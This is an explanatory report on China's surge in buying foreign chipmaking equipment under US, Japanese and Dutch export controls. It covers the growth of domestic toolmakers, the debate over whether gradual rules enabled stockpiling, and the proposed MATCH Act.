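# China's stockpiling of chipmaking tools and its domestic toolmakers under US export controls

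## The machines, the export rules and the buying surge

Chipmaking tools, also called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, are the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips in factories called fabs. Five companies make most of these tools: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. They hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market, and China is their largest customer. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what they may sell there, to keep China from making advanced chips for military and AI use. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own rules in 2023. Over the same years Chinese chipmakers bought foreign tools in record amounts, and Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC grew fast. Officials, companies and analysts disagree about how much of the buying the rules caused, and about whether stricter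 rules would slow China down or push it to build its own machines sooner.

### How a chip is made, and on whose machines

A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating the same few operations for each. Deposition tools lay a thin film on the wafer. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool then cuts that pattern into the film beneath. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to set its electrical properties. Between steps, inspection tools measure the result and look for defects, since a flaw in one layer can ruin the layers above it. Making a single chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan US congressional panel that obtained sales data from all five foreign toolmakers for a 2025 investigation.

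No company makes tools for every step. ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, and its only sizeable rivals, Canon and Nikon of Japan, sell mainly older kinds of machine. Applied Materials sells tools for most steps except lithography. Lam and Tokyo Electron compete in etching, deposition and cleaning, and Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. KLA specialises in inspection.

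Lithography decides how fine a pattern can be. A standard optical formula gives the limit for one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k is a process factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.27. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. Immersion models add a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35 and reduces the half-pitch to roughly 39 nanometres, or one line every 77 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print far finer lines in a single exposure.

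A 7 nm chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart at its tightest wiring, since node names no longer refer to a measurement. An immersion machine cannot print lines that close together in one exposure, so the fab prints every other line, 80 nanometres apart, and then fills the gaps with a second exposure through a different mask. Another method coats the sides of coarse printed lines with a thin film and then strips the lines away, leaving two fine lines in place of each coarse one. Engineers call both methods multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time, adds etching and deposition work, and risks misaligning the pattern by a few nanometres. According to the Select Committee, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can print 7 nm chips in volume this way on an older ASML immersion model, the NXT:1980i, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield. Fabs making 28 nm chips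 also routinely use this machine, which has complicated every attempt to write an export rule for it.

### The rules and their dates

| Measure | Announced | In effect | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal of EUV | 2019, by withholding a licence | 2019 | EUV machines, for any buyer in China |
| First broad US controls | 7 October 2022 | 7–21 October 2022 | US tools and US personnel for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips |
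| Japanese controls | 31 March 2023 (draft) | 23 July 2023 | 23 kinds of advanced tool |
| Dutch controls | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023, with deliveries under existing licences until 31 December | ASML's newest immersion models, NXT:2000i and later |
| Second US round | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | Adds older immersion models, including the NXT:1980i, for advanced fabs only |
| Third US round | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, parts of it on 31 December | Foreign-made tools from countries without an exemption; more Chinese firms on the Entity List |

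The American rules define advanced chips as logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, flash memory with 128 layers or more, and working memory (DRAM) at roughly 18 nm and below. Country-wide controls, which bar a tool from every buyer in China, cover EUV, the newest immersion machines and a few dozen other tools that only advanced production needs. Nearly all other tools fall under entity-based controls, which bar sales only to named companies or fabs. Many of these are on the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence.

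The December 2024 export controls rely on the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In principle, the rule can cover almost any foreign chipmaking tool, because almost all of them contain a chip made with such technology. But the Commerce Department exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the rule does not cover most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron ship from their home countries.

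Few binding restrictions have followed. The Netherlands took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from Washington in September 2024, and added some inspection and measuring tools to its own list from April 2025. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule would have closed off the simplest workaround, buying through a subsidiary, but the department suspended it after six weeks, for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* reported that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to widen the bans, was still a proposal in late November 2026.

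### What China bought, and when

China imported more than $41 billion of chipmaking tools in 2021, according to customs data reported by Quartz, so the surge began from a high base. Imports in 2023 were almost $40 billion, up 14% according to Tsui (2024) in *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*, which implies about $35 billion for 2022. In 2024 they reached $47.1 billion, with Japan the largest source at $14.3 billion, according to customs data cited in TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* counted a record $51.1 billion for 2025, up 4%. That implies about $49 billion for 2024, so Silverado probably includes a slightly wider range of goods. In March 2026, TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) described imports as still growing,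 though more slowly.

The 14% rise for 2023 understates the growth in chipmaking tool imports because it covers a broad customs category. According to Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions*, that category includes machines for making blank wafers and flat-panel displays. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* excludes those machines and puts 2023 imports at $27.4 billion, up 46%.

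All of the growth in imports in 2023 came after the Japanese rule took effect on 23 July. Imports in the first seven months fell to $18 billion, from $21.6 billion in the same months of 2022, according to customs figures in Mobile World Live. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves about $22 billion for August to December 2023, up from around $13.5 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, imports rose 93% and lithography imports from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold, according to a Nikkei analysis summarised by China Economic Review.

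The pattern is clearest in imports of Dutch lithography machines. In January 2023 ASML forecast that its sales to China that year would be about €2.2 billion ($2.36 billion). Shen reported in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that Chinese customs had already logged $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography imports by the end of July. During the four months between the Dutch rule and the end of the delivery period, customs recorded 21 Dutch machines worth $672.5 million in October and 16 worth $762.7 million in November, ten times the value of a year before, according to TrendForce (2023). In December, the last month in which ASML could deliver under its old licences, chip equipment imports from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion, compared with $110 million in December 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Sweeps Semiconductor Equipment Market... The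 Long Road to 'Self-Sufficiency'*.

TrendForce (2024) reported that imports fell 41% in January 2024, to $666 million for 20 machines, and another 41% in February, to $390 million for 12. Even so, February's imports were double those of February 2023. The average price per machine rose from about $32 million in October to $48 million in November, and was back to $33 million in January. One plausible explanation is that buyers took the more expensive NXT:2000i series while they could, then kept buying the NXT:1980i, which most buyers could still get. This fits the Select Committee's data, in which Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero.

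### What the toolmakers' accounts add

China's direct imports from the United States understate American toolmakers' sales there, because customs data record where a shipment comes from and these companies have moved much of their production to Southeast Asia. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

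Company revenue avoids that problem. The Select Committee put the five toolmakers' combined sales to China at $38 billion in fiscal 2024, which was 39% of their worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. This total includes servicing and parts as well as machines, but excludes smaller foreign suppliers. Because the firms' fiscal years end in different months, it also includes a good part of the buying surge of late 2023. It counts sales to fabs located in China, which could include the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

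All but two of the shares in the table below come from company accounts, as reported by Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*, Mobile World Live, KrASIA and Tom's Hardware. Lam's figure for fiscal 2024 is calculated by dividing figures in the Select Committee's data. ASML's figure for 2026 is the company's own October forecast, as reported by Zhang (2026) in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

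| Company | China's share of sales in or near 2024 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 36% (2024); 49% in the second quarter | 29.1% (2025); about 20% (2026, forecast) |
| Tokyo Electron | 50% (April–June 2024) | above 40% (fiscal 2025); about 35% (year to March 2026, forecast) |
| Applied Materials | 45% (quarter around the end of 2023) | above 30% (fiscal 2025) |
| Lam Research | about 42% (fiscal 2024) | above 30% (fiscal 2025) |
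| KLA | 41% (last quarter of 2023) | above 30% (fiscal 2025) |

The fall in these shares does not mean China is buying much less. Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026) gives figures from SEMI, the industry's trade association, which collects invoices from its member companies and sorts them by region. China's total was almost unchanged, at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025. The world total rose 15%, mostly because of spending on AI chips in Taiwan and South Korea, so China's share fell from 42% to 37%. World billings in the second quarter of 2026 were 23% higher than a year earlier (SEMI, 2026). In a market growing this fast, the drop in China's share of ASML's sales from 29% to 20% could reflect only a modest fall in euros.

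In 2024, 59% of the lithography machines that ASML sold went to China, but China supplied only 36% of ASML's revenue because it buys none of the EUV machines, which are by far the most expensive. China's share of immersion DUV units rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Unit counts are a better guide than dollar figures to how many 7 nm or 28 nm wafers China could one day process, and they rose faster than any of those figures.

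### Three things behind a rise in imports

The word "stockpiling" is commonly used for three kinds of purchase that look the same in customs data. A machine may sit in a warehouse. It may go straight into a fab, but a year or two sooner than the buyer would have ordered it without the threat of a ban. Or it may equip a fab that the owner would have built on the same schedule under any rules.

There is little direct evidence that machines are sitting idle. Vaux, in *China is Turning up the Heat in this Cold Market (September Update)*, wrote that China was hoarding equipment it had not yet put to use, and warned of overcapacity in older chips. More recent reports also suggest this but don't prove it. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) relayed a finding by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a think tank, that China has built up hundreds of ASML's immersion machines. Gerke, in *China hortet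 ASML-Technik*, described a stock large enough for several years of expansion, and Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) said the buyers wanted a three-year stock. But delivery totals include machines already running. Counting the idle ones would require installation records from each fab, which Chinese chipmakers have no reason to publish. Some machines may also be used for spares. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese fabs were taking consumable parts from one tool to repair another.

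The case for early purchases is much stronger, at least for late 2023. Imports peaked in the last month of permitted deliveries, and the peak was highest for the goods that were about to become unavailable. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), attributed the surge to a spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". However, ASML needed about 18 months to fill an order in 2023, so the machines that arrived in the fourth quarter were ordered in the middle of 2022, as Jan-Peter Kleinhans of the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung told the South China Morning Post, in remarks carried by TechNode. That was before the first broad American controls and the later Dutch ones. Buyers could not have been reacting to the text of the Dutch rule, though they may still have acted out of fear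 of further limits, since EUV had been off limits for three years. The deadline could have changed the order of delivery, and slack demand elsewhere in 2023 would have made it easier for Chinese customers to move up the queue.

China's total imports of chipmaking tools reached new highs in 2024 and 2025. If buyers had only moved later purchases forward to 2023, imports should have fallen afterward. ASML expected its exports of some mid-range machines to China to fall by 10–15% in 2024, but China's share of its revenue rose. Each new threat of restrictions may have set off another round of early orders, or underlying demand may have been growing anyway.

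There is good evidence that China is building new fabs. Silverado links the 2025 record to new capacity for older-generation chips, and TechInsights found that imports were increasingly going to Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, where the big fabs are. CXMT and YMTC, China's leading makers of DRAM and flash memory, are also expanding, and Yole Group names this as a main reason for equipment purchases. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that he expects continued fab building to support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond. Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, and a 2015 state roadmap set targets for domestically made lithography machines.

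It is still hard to establish whether any single fab would have been built anyway. Some exist because of American restrictions. When the United States cut Huawei off from foreign chip suppliers, the company began to back a network of fabs inside China, and those fabs bought large amounts of foreign tools. The controls helped to create this demand, so the purchases fit neither category in an estimate that sorts imports into "stockpiled" and "normal".

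By 2026 buyers had another reason to order early. 김 (2026), in *신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, reports that the AI boom has caused a worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools, with longer delivery times for new machines and even second-hand ones running short. A Chinese fab that wants a tool in 2028 has to order it well ahead, whatever Congress does. An early order in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the buyer fears export rules than one in 2023, when demand outside China was soft and tools were easier to get.

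## The argument that gradual and partial controls let China stockpile

Several American critics blame much of this buying on the design of the export rules. They argue that governments tightened the rules in small steps, gave long notice, and left gaps through which Chinese chipmakers could buy most of what they wanted. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP based on an eleven-month investigation, makes this argument most fully. The committee concluded that the "piecemeal nature" of American controls on named companies had "allowed China to acquire vast stockpiles" of sophisticated tools, which Chinese firms use both to make chips and to develop their own machines. The committee objects to sales that the law permitted. It did not look for illegal sales and does not allege any.

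Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had made a similar argument in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* in November 2024. He wrote that "half measures" bring few of the strategic benefits of strict controls but nearly all the costs, because American firms move production abroad and China invests in its own toolmakers anyway. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* argues more narrowly that the ban on EUV has worked, but that the 2022 rules left older immersion machines on sale, and that SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, now use them to make near-frontier chips.

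These critics combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that loose rules permitted purchases that stricter rules would have stopped. The second is that the prospect of stricter rules led Chinese fabs to buy more, or sooner, than they would have with no rules at all. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### Long notice and expected updates

Six months passed between the announcement of the Dutch rule in June 2023 and ASML's last permitted deliveries of its newest immersion machines. Buyers had some warning even before the announcement. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described gaps in the agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands while it was still only verbal. Early in 2023, Lu's *US export controls might be rolled out in stages* reported a forecast by DIGITIMES Research that the controls could eventually cover every immersion machine.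 That wider ban is still only a bill in Congress, so buyers of the older models have had more than three years' warning.

The American updates were also easy to foresee. US officials have said since 2022 that they would revise the controls every year, and new rounds followed in October 2023 and December 2024. CSIS considers buying ahead of these updates the most likely explanation for the foreign toolmakers' growth in China, and compares it to Huawei's earlier purchase of several years' worth of American chips before Washington closed the loopholes. But CSIS's own revenue data show that sales by the three American toolmakers grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, including years with hardly any controls. Fast growth after 2022 is therefore weak evidence of stockpiling on its own, and the monthly import peaks of late 2023 are better evidence.

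A partial ban also redirected demand, as Chinese buyers switched their orders from ASML's newest immersion machines to the older NXT:1980i. China's share of ASML's dry lithography machines, which print coarser patterns, rose as well, from 36% in 2022 to 52% and then 64%. Of the 418 lithography machines of all kinds that ASML sold in 2024, about 247 went to China. China's share can rise because other customers buy less, but that cannot explain why orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

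The ban did deny China some capability. According to the Select Committee, the barred machines can work on 5 nm chips and in some cases 3 nm ones, though probably at reduced yields. Both are more advanced than the 7 nm chips that SMIC can make in volume on the NXT:1980i.

EUV is the critics' best comparison. In July 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for an EUV sale to SMIC. ASML had no grace period for deliveries and no older EUV model it could still sell to China, so China has no stock of its EUV machines. However, it was easier for ASML to give up a product it had not yet delivered to China than one that Chinese fabs were buying every month.

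### Companies not yet on the list

Entity-based controls work only if officials identify the right companies in time. The US government restricted PXW, a chipmaker in Huawei's network of fabs, in December 2022. The state investment company that owns PXW also owns two other chipmakers, SwaySure and PST, but the government did not list either until December 2024. In the meantime, SwaySure and PST each ranked among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five foreign toolmakers. The Affiliates Rule would not necessarily have closed this gap, because it covers companies that a listed firm owns, not companies that share an owner with one.

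The Select Committee tried to measure the effect with sales data. It counts a buyer as restricted if the buyer or a known affiliate appears on any of three US government lists. Only one of these, the Entity List, limits exports; the other two cover investment and links to the Chinese military. For each toolmaker, the committee calculated the share of China revenue from buyers already restricted at the time of sale and the share from buyers restricted by February 2025. The difference is the share from buyers that the government restricted only after the sale.

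| Share of China revenue | Lam, 2023 | Lam, 2024 | Tokyo Electron, 2023 | Tokyo Electron, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% | 24.6% | 21.3% |
| Buyers restricted by February 2025 | 39% | 59% | 47.2% | 51.3% |
| Buyers restricted only after the sale (difference) | 10% | 52% | 22.6% | 30.0% |

Buyers that were not yet restricted, but would be by February 2025, grew from about a tenth of Lam Research's China revenue to just over half in a single year. Lam's sales to buyers already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the two groups together rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, so sales to the not-yet-restricted buyers must have risen by about $2.9 billion. The committee says cautiously that Lam "may have" shifted sales from one group to the other, and that the new customers were filling the same role as the old ones.

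The government restricted these companies partly because they had become important, so a group chosen from the 2025 lists will tend to show rising purchases whatever the rules were. Several of the companies were also equipping new fabs at the time. The Tokyo Electron figures help separate these effects from those of the restrictions, since most American entity-based rules did not bind the Japanese company. Its share from not-yet-restricted buyers rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with 42 at Lam. New fabs were evidently buying more from both firms, but a shift nearly six times as large at Lam is hard to explain without the American restrictions.

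The memory maker CXMT is another example. It is under some US restrictions, but in October 2025 it was not on the Entity List. CXJD, which has the same ultimate owner, was under no restrictions and bought from all five toolmakers. The committee believes the two companies support each other's work.

### Looser allied rules and the licences for SMIC

Listing a company mainly stopped sales by American firms. In 2024 Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were under US restrictions at the time, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Between 2022 and 2024 the three American firms' sales to restricted companies fell by 56%, while Tokyo Electron and ASML's combined sales to them more than tripled, according to the Select Committee.

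The same data suggest that all these toolmakers were equipping much the same fabs. Companies under restrictions by February 2025 accounted for 20% of worldwide 2024 revenue at two of the American toolmakers and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron. Companies already under restrictions when they bought accounted for only 2% at the two American firms, but 9% at ASML and Tokyo Electron. The American firms largely stopped selling to customers once Washington listed them, while ASML and Tokyo Electron largely continued. This difference mattered most in the chipmaking steps where Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American firms.

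Early data for 2025 showed ASML and Tokyo Electron selling somewhat less to restricted companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The committee could not tell whether the two toolmakers were cutting back or only delaying sales until later in the year.

Washington also granted exceptions to its rules. When the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. It considered everything else case by case. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to sell to SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The department approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without action and had yet to decide 32. Another toolmaker applied for 66 over a similar period, and the department approved 39 and denied 5. Across both companies, it approved 57% of the applications and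 denied 10%.

These numbers may overstate the problem, because the committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced tools, and a licence count doesn't measure the value of the goods. But many etching, deposition and cleaning tools work for both old and new nodes, so a tool licensed for 28 nm production can also be useful on a 7 nm line. The licences are the clearest case of purchases that the rules permitted, since officials reviewed them one by one.

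### What stricter rules would have changed

Order backlogs probably explain part of the 2023 surge, as Jan-Peter Kleinhans argued from ASML's long lead times. ASML's 2023 annual report, which T0@st quoted on the hardware site TechPowerUp, fits this account. It says that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because world demand exceeded supply, and that other customers changed the timing of their purchases in 2023. Shen described a rush of Chinese orders before the Dutch limits began. Both could be true, but with a wait of about 18 months, few of the machines ordered in that rush could have arrived by December.

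The backlog does less to support the case for the delivery period, because an immediate ban would have blocked those machines regardless of when buyers had ordered them.

A stronger defence is that many of the tools went to fabs making older chips, which American policy deliberately allowed. CSIS cites a 2002 government review that described the goal as withholding advanced equipment from China while selling it older equipment. By that standard, the recent controls did much of what their designers wanted. China bought fewer advanced tools and more mature-node tools than it otherwise would have. The advanced tools it did not buy went to fabs in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Many foreign chipmakers were wary of investing in mature nodes because they feared Chinese overcapacity.

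The Select Committee rejects the older goal. It wants the government to list makers of logic chips at 45 nm and below, instead of 16/14 nm and below, because military systems depend on those chips too. It also warns, without a documented case, that Chinese firms "could be diverting" NXT:1980i machines from 28 nm fabs to advanced production. Much of the disagreement over whether the controls failed is therefore about what they were supposed to prevent. The committee sees a new 28 nm fab in Shanghai as a failure of the controls, but such a fab is an intended result of the policy that CSIS describes.

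Even so, the committee credits the controls with some success on advanced chips. It found that China's capacity for advanced logic, mostly at SMIC, had grown only a little since 2020, and that Chinese companies still had a low single-digit share of the world market. Capacity grew this little despite several years of record tool purchases, which fits the view that most of the machines went to older nodes.

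Gradual steps may also have been needed to win allied cooperation. If Washington had barred only American tools in 2022, Tokyo Electron could have taken over many of the lost sales, and ASML could have kept shipping its best immersion machines. CSIS considers it important that the Biden administration brought in Japan and the Netherlands, even though their rules never fully matched the American ones. Washington still exempted both countries from the foreign direct product rule in December 2024. Nobody can know whether the Dutch government would have accepted a full immersion ban in 2022. In private letters to the Japanese and Dutch governments in October 2024, the leaders of the Select Committee acknowledged the allies' costs but warned that controls that take a year or more to update would lose their effect.

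### Machines waiting for a fab

In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the tools and spare parts they had already bought. A month later a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS took these remarks as confirmation that many tools were still waiting to be installed. The inference is reasonable, and the executives knew their customers well, but "digesting" a purchase could also mean running new machines below capacity.

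Their forecast of a fall was wrong for chipmaking tools as a whole, since Chinese imports set records in 2024 and 2025. In lithography, China's purchases from ASML did fall from their peak, but later than forecast. China accounted for about 14% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. ASML's total sales that quarter were €9.3 billion, including €2.8 billion for servicing and upgrades. China's share was therefore between €0.9 billion and €1.3 billion, depending on whether the percentage includes servicing. Even the lower figure is well above what ASML had expected before the surge, which was €2.2 billion a year, or about €0.55 billion a quarter.

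The most specific evidence of a reserve is a September 2026 Financial Times report that CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC had bought enough of ASML's DUV machines to cover three years of expansion. 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026) and Rahmoune's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* (2026) repeat the finding but do not independently confirm it. If it is right, a new ban on sales would not limit the two companies' lithography capacity until about 2029, as long as they can keep the machines running. The purchases could well have been legal, since the American control on the NXT:1980i, as the Select Committee describes it, applies to advanced logic fabs, and these companies make memory.

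Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reported a nationwide estimate of 343 immersion machines, including 270 ASML models able to make 7 nm chips. Like the other totals, this one probably includes machines already in use.

### How many AI chips the machines have yielded

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, and the Select Committee collected widely varying estimates of their 2025 output. The US government expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips. Press reports put production at the equivalent of 250,000 units of the Ascend 910C, the company's most powerful chip at the time. One analysis estimated 800,000, but that figure depended on a stockpile of memory wafers that a foundry may have supplied in breach of export rules. Its forecast for 2026 was lower, at around 300,000 if memory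 stayed scarce.

American companies, by comparison, expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even the highest estimate for Huawei is less than 6% of that. The gap in computing power is wider, because many of the American chips were Nvidia Blackwell models with two to four times the performance of a 910C.

Poor yields account for some of the shortfall, though perhaps less than they once did. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, roughly double that of comparable processes at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. The usual unit is defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is approximately:

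yield = e^(−chip area × defect density)

For a large AI chip of 6 square centimetres, the calculated yield is about 43% at SMIC and 66% at TSMC, so SMIC would get roughly two-thirds as many working chips from each wafer as TSMC.

The expected fall to 300,000 chips in 2026 had a different cause, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and placed close to the AI processor. Some analysts think China's supply of HBM limits Huawei more than anything else. If they are right, extra immersion machines at SMIC would add few finished AI chips for now. The reserve at CXMT could matter more, because CXMT plans to make HBM on a large scale. If it succeeds, Huawei could get many more finished AI chips from the immersion machines SMIC already has.

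## The argument over a country-wide ban and a ban on servicing

Critics of the gradual approach want Congress to write stricter controls into law. Their bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. It would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to almost every buyer in China, restrict the servicing of tools that leading Chinese chipmakers already own, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt equal rules. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced it in April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. ASML and the Dutch government oppose it. By early December, it was close to a final vote as part of the annual defence bill.

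### What the bill would change

As introduced, the bill's country-wide ban covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its "overlay or other performance characteristics" and whatever kind of chip the buyer makes. Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer's pattern with the layer below. Current rules use it to separate ASML's newest immersion models from the older NXT:1980i. The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

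The bill places other restrictions on "covered facilities", which include any Chinese-owned fab in China that makes advanced chips and any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong owns or has ever owned. Fabs that share an owner with one of these companies or manufacture at its direction are also covered. This wording seems aimed at networks like Huawei's, where unlisted sister companies of a restricted fab kept buying foreign tools for two years. The original text required officials to refuse licences for nearly any tool, part or service going to a covered facility. It defined servicing broadly to include installation, calibration, repairs, software updates and training, whether in person or remote.

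If an allied government had not adopted equivalent rules after 150 days, Washington would use the foreign direct product rule to apply its own to that country's exports. For the Netherlands and Japan, this would largely undo the exemption of December 2024. The Commerce Department could claim authority over finished machines, or restrict the use of American components that ASML and Tokyo Electron need to build them. Companies that defied the rule could be fined, have assets seized or lose access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

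The Commerce Department could do most of this today by regulation. But as ChinaTalk points out, it has made no substantive update to the chip controls since December 2024, and the Trump administration has considered loosening them. A statute would remove much of that discretion, and a later president could not repeal it alone, but the bill as introduced would expire after five years.

### What the sponsors cut, and the route through the defence bill

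The sponsors circulated a milder draft on 16 April. It dropped a country-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures and come mainly from Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. American rules already restrict these tools for advanced fabs. The draft also softened the presumption that officials would refuse servicing licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. Tom's Hardware reported that the April draft still named all five chipmakers, while *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking* mentions only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

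The National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy for the coming year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so attaching a contested bill to it is a reliable way to get the bill through. In July 2026 Senate negotiators planned to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three bills.

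On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defence bill, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that Congress expected to vote before its holiday recess. As of 5 December the bill was not yet law.

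Negotiators have also weakened the servicing rule again. In the version Faisal describes, ASML and Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not be banned outright from doing so. The rule's effect would then depend on how the Commerce Department, which has often licensed sales to SMIC, handled the applications.

### The case against the bill

ASML has called the bill a bad idea and says that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). This is plausible, because a fab that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic one. Once it has to buy the domestic machine, the Chinese toolmaker gains revenue and a customer running its machines every day, which is how toolmakers find and fix faults. The argument could be right even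 though ASML has a commercial interest in making it.

The Dutch government objects mainly to American jurisdiction over Dutch exporters. In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch MPs wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected (*U.S. push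 to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Jetten has since announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

A similar dispute ended badly for Washington in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk recalls the episode but expects less trouble this time, because Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years and the bill threatens particular companies more than either country's security. ChinaTalk also ranks the issue well below other allied grievances, such as American threats to annex Greenland. The Dutch campaign of November and December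 suggests that The Hague takes it more seriously than that.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is probably close to all of the company's annual sales in China, since China's 20% share of revenue, annualized from the second quarter of 2026, would be about €7.4 billion. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 reports. That is about half of China's current share, so the bank may expect some sales to China to continue or other customers to buy some of the machines.

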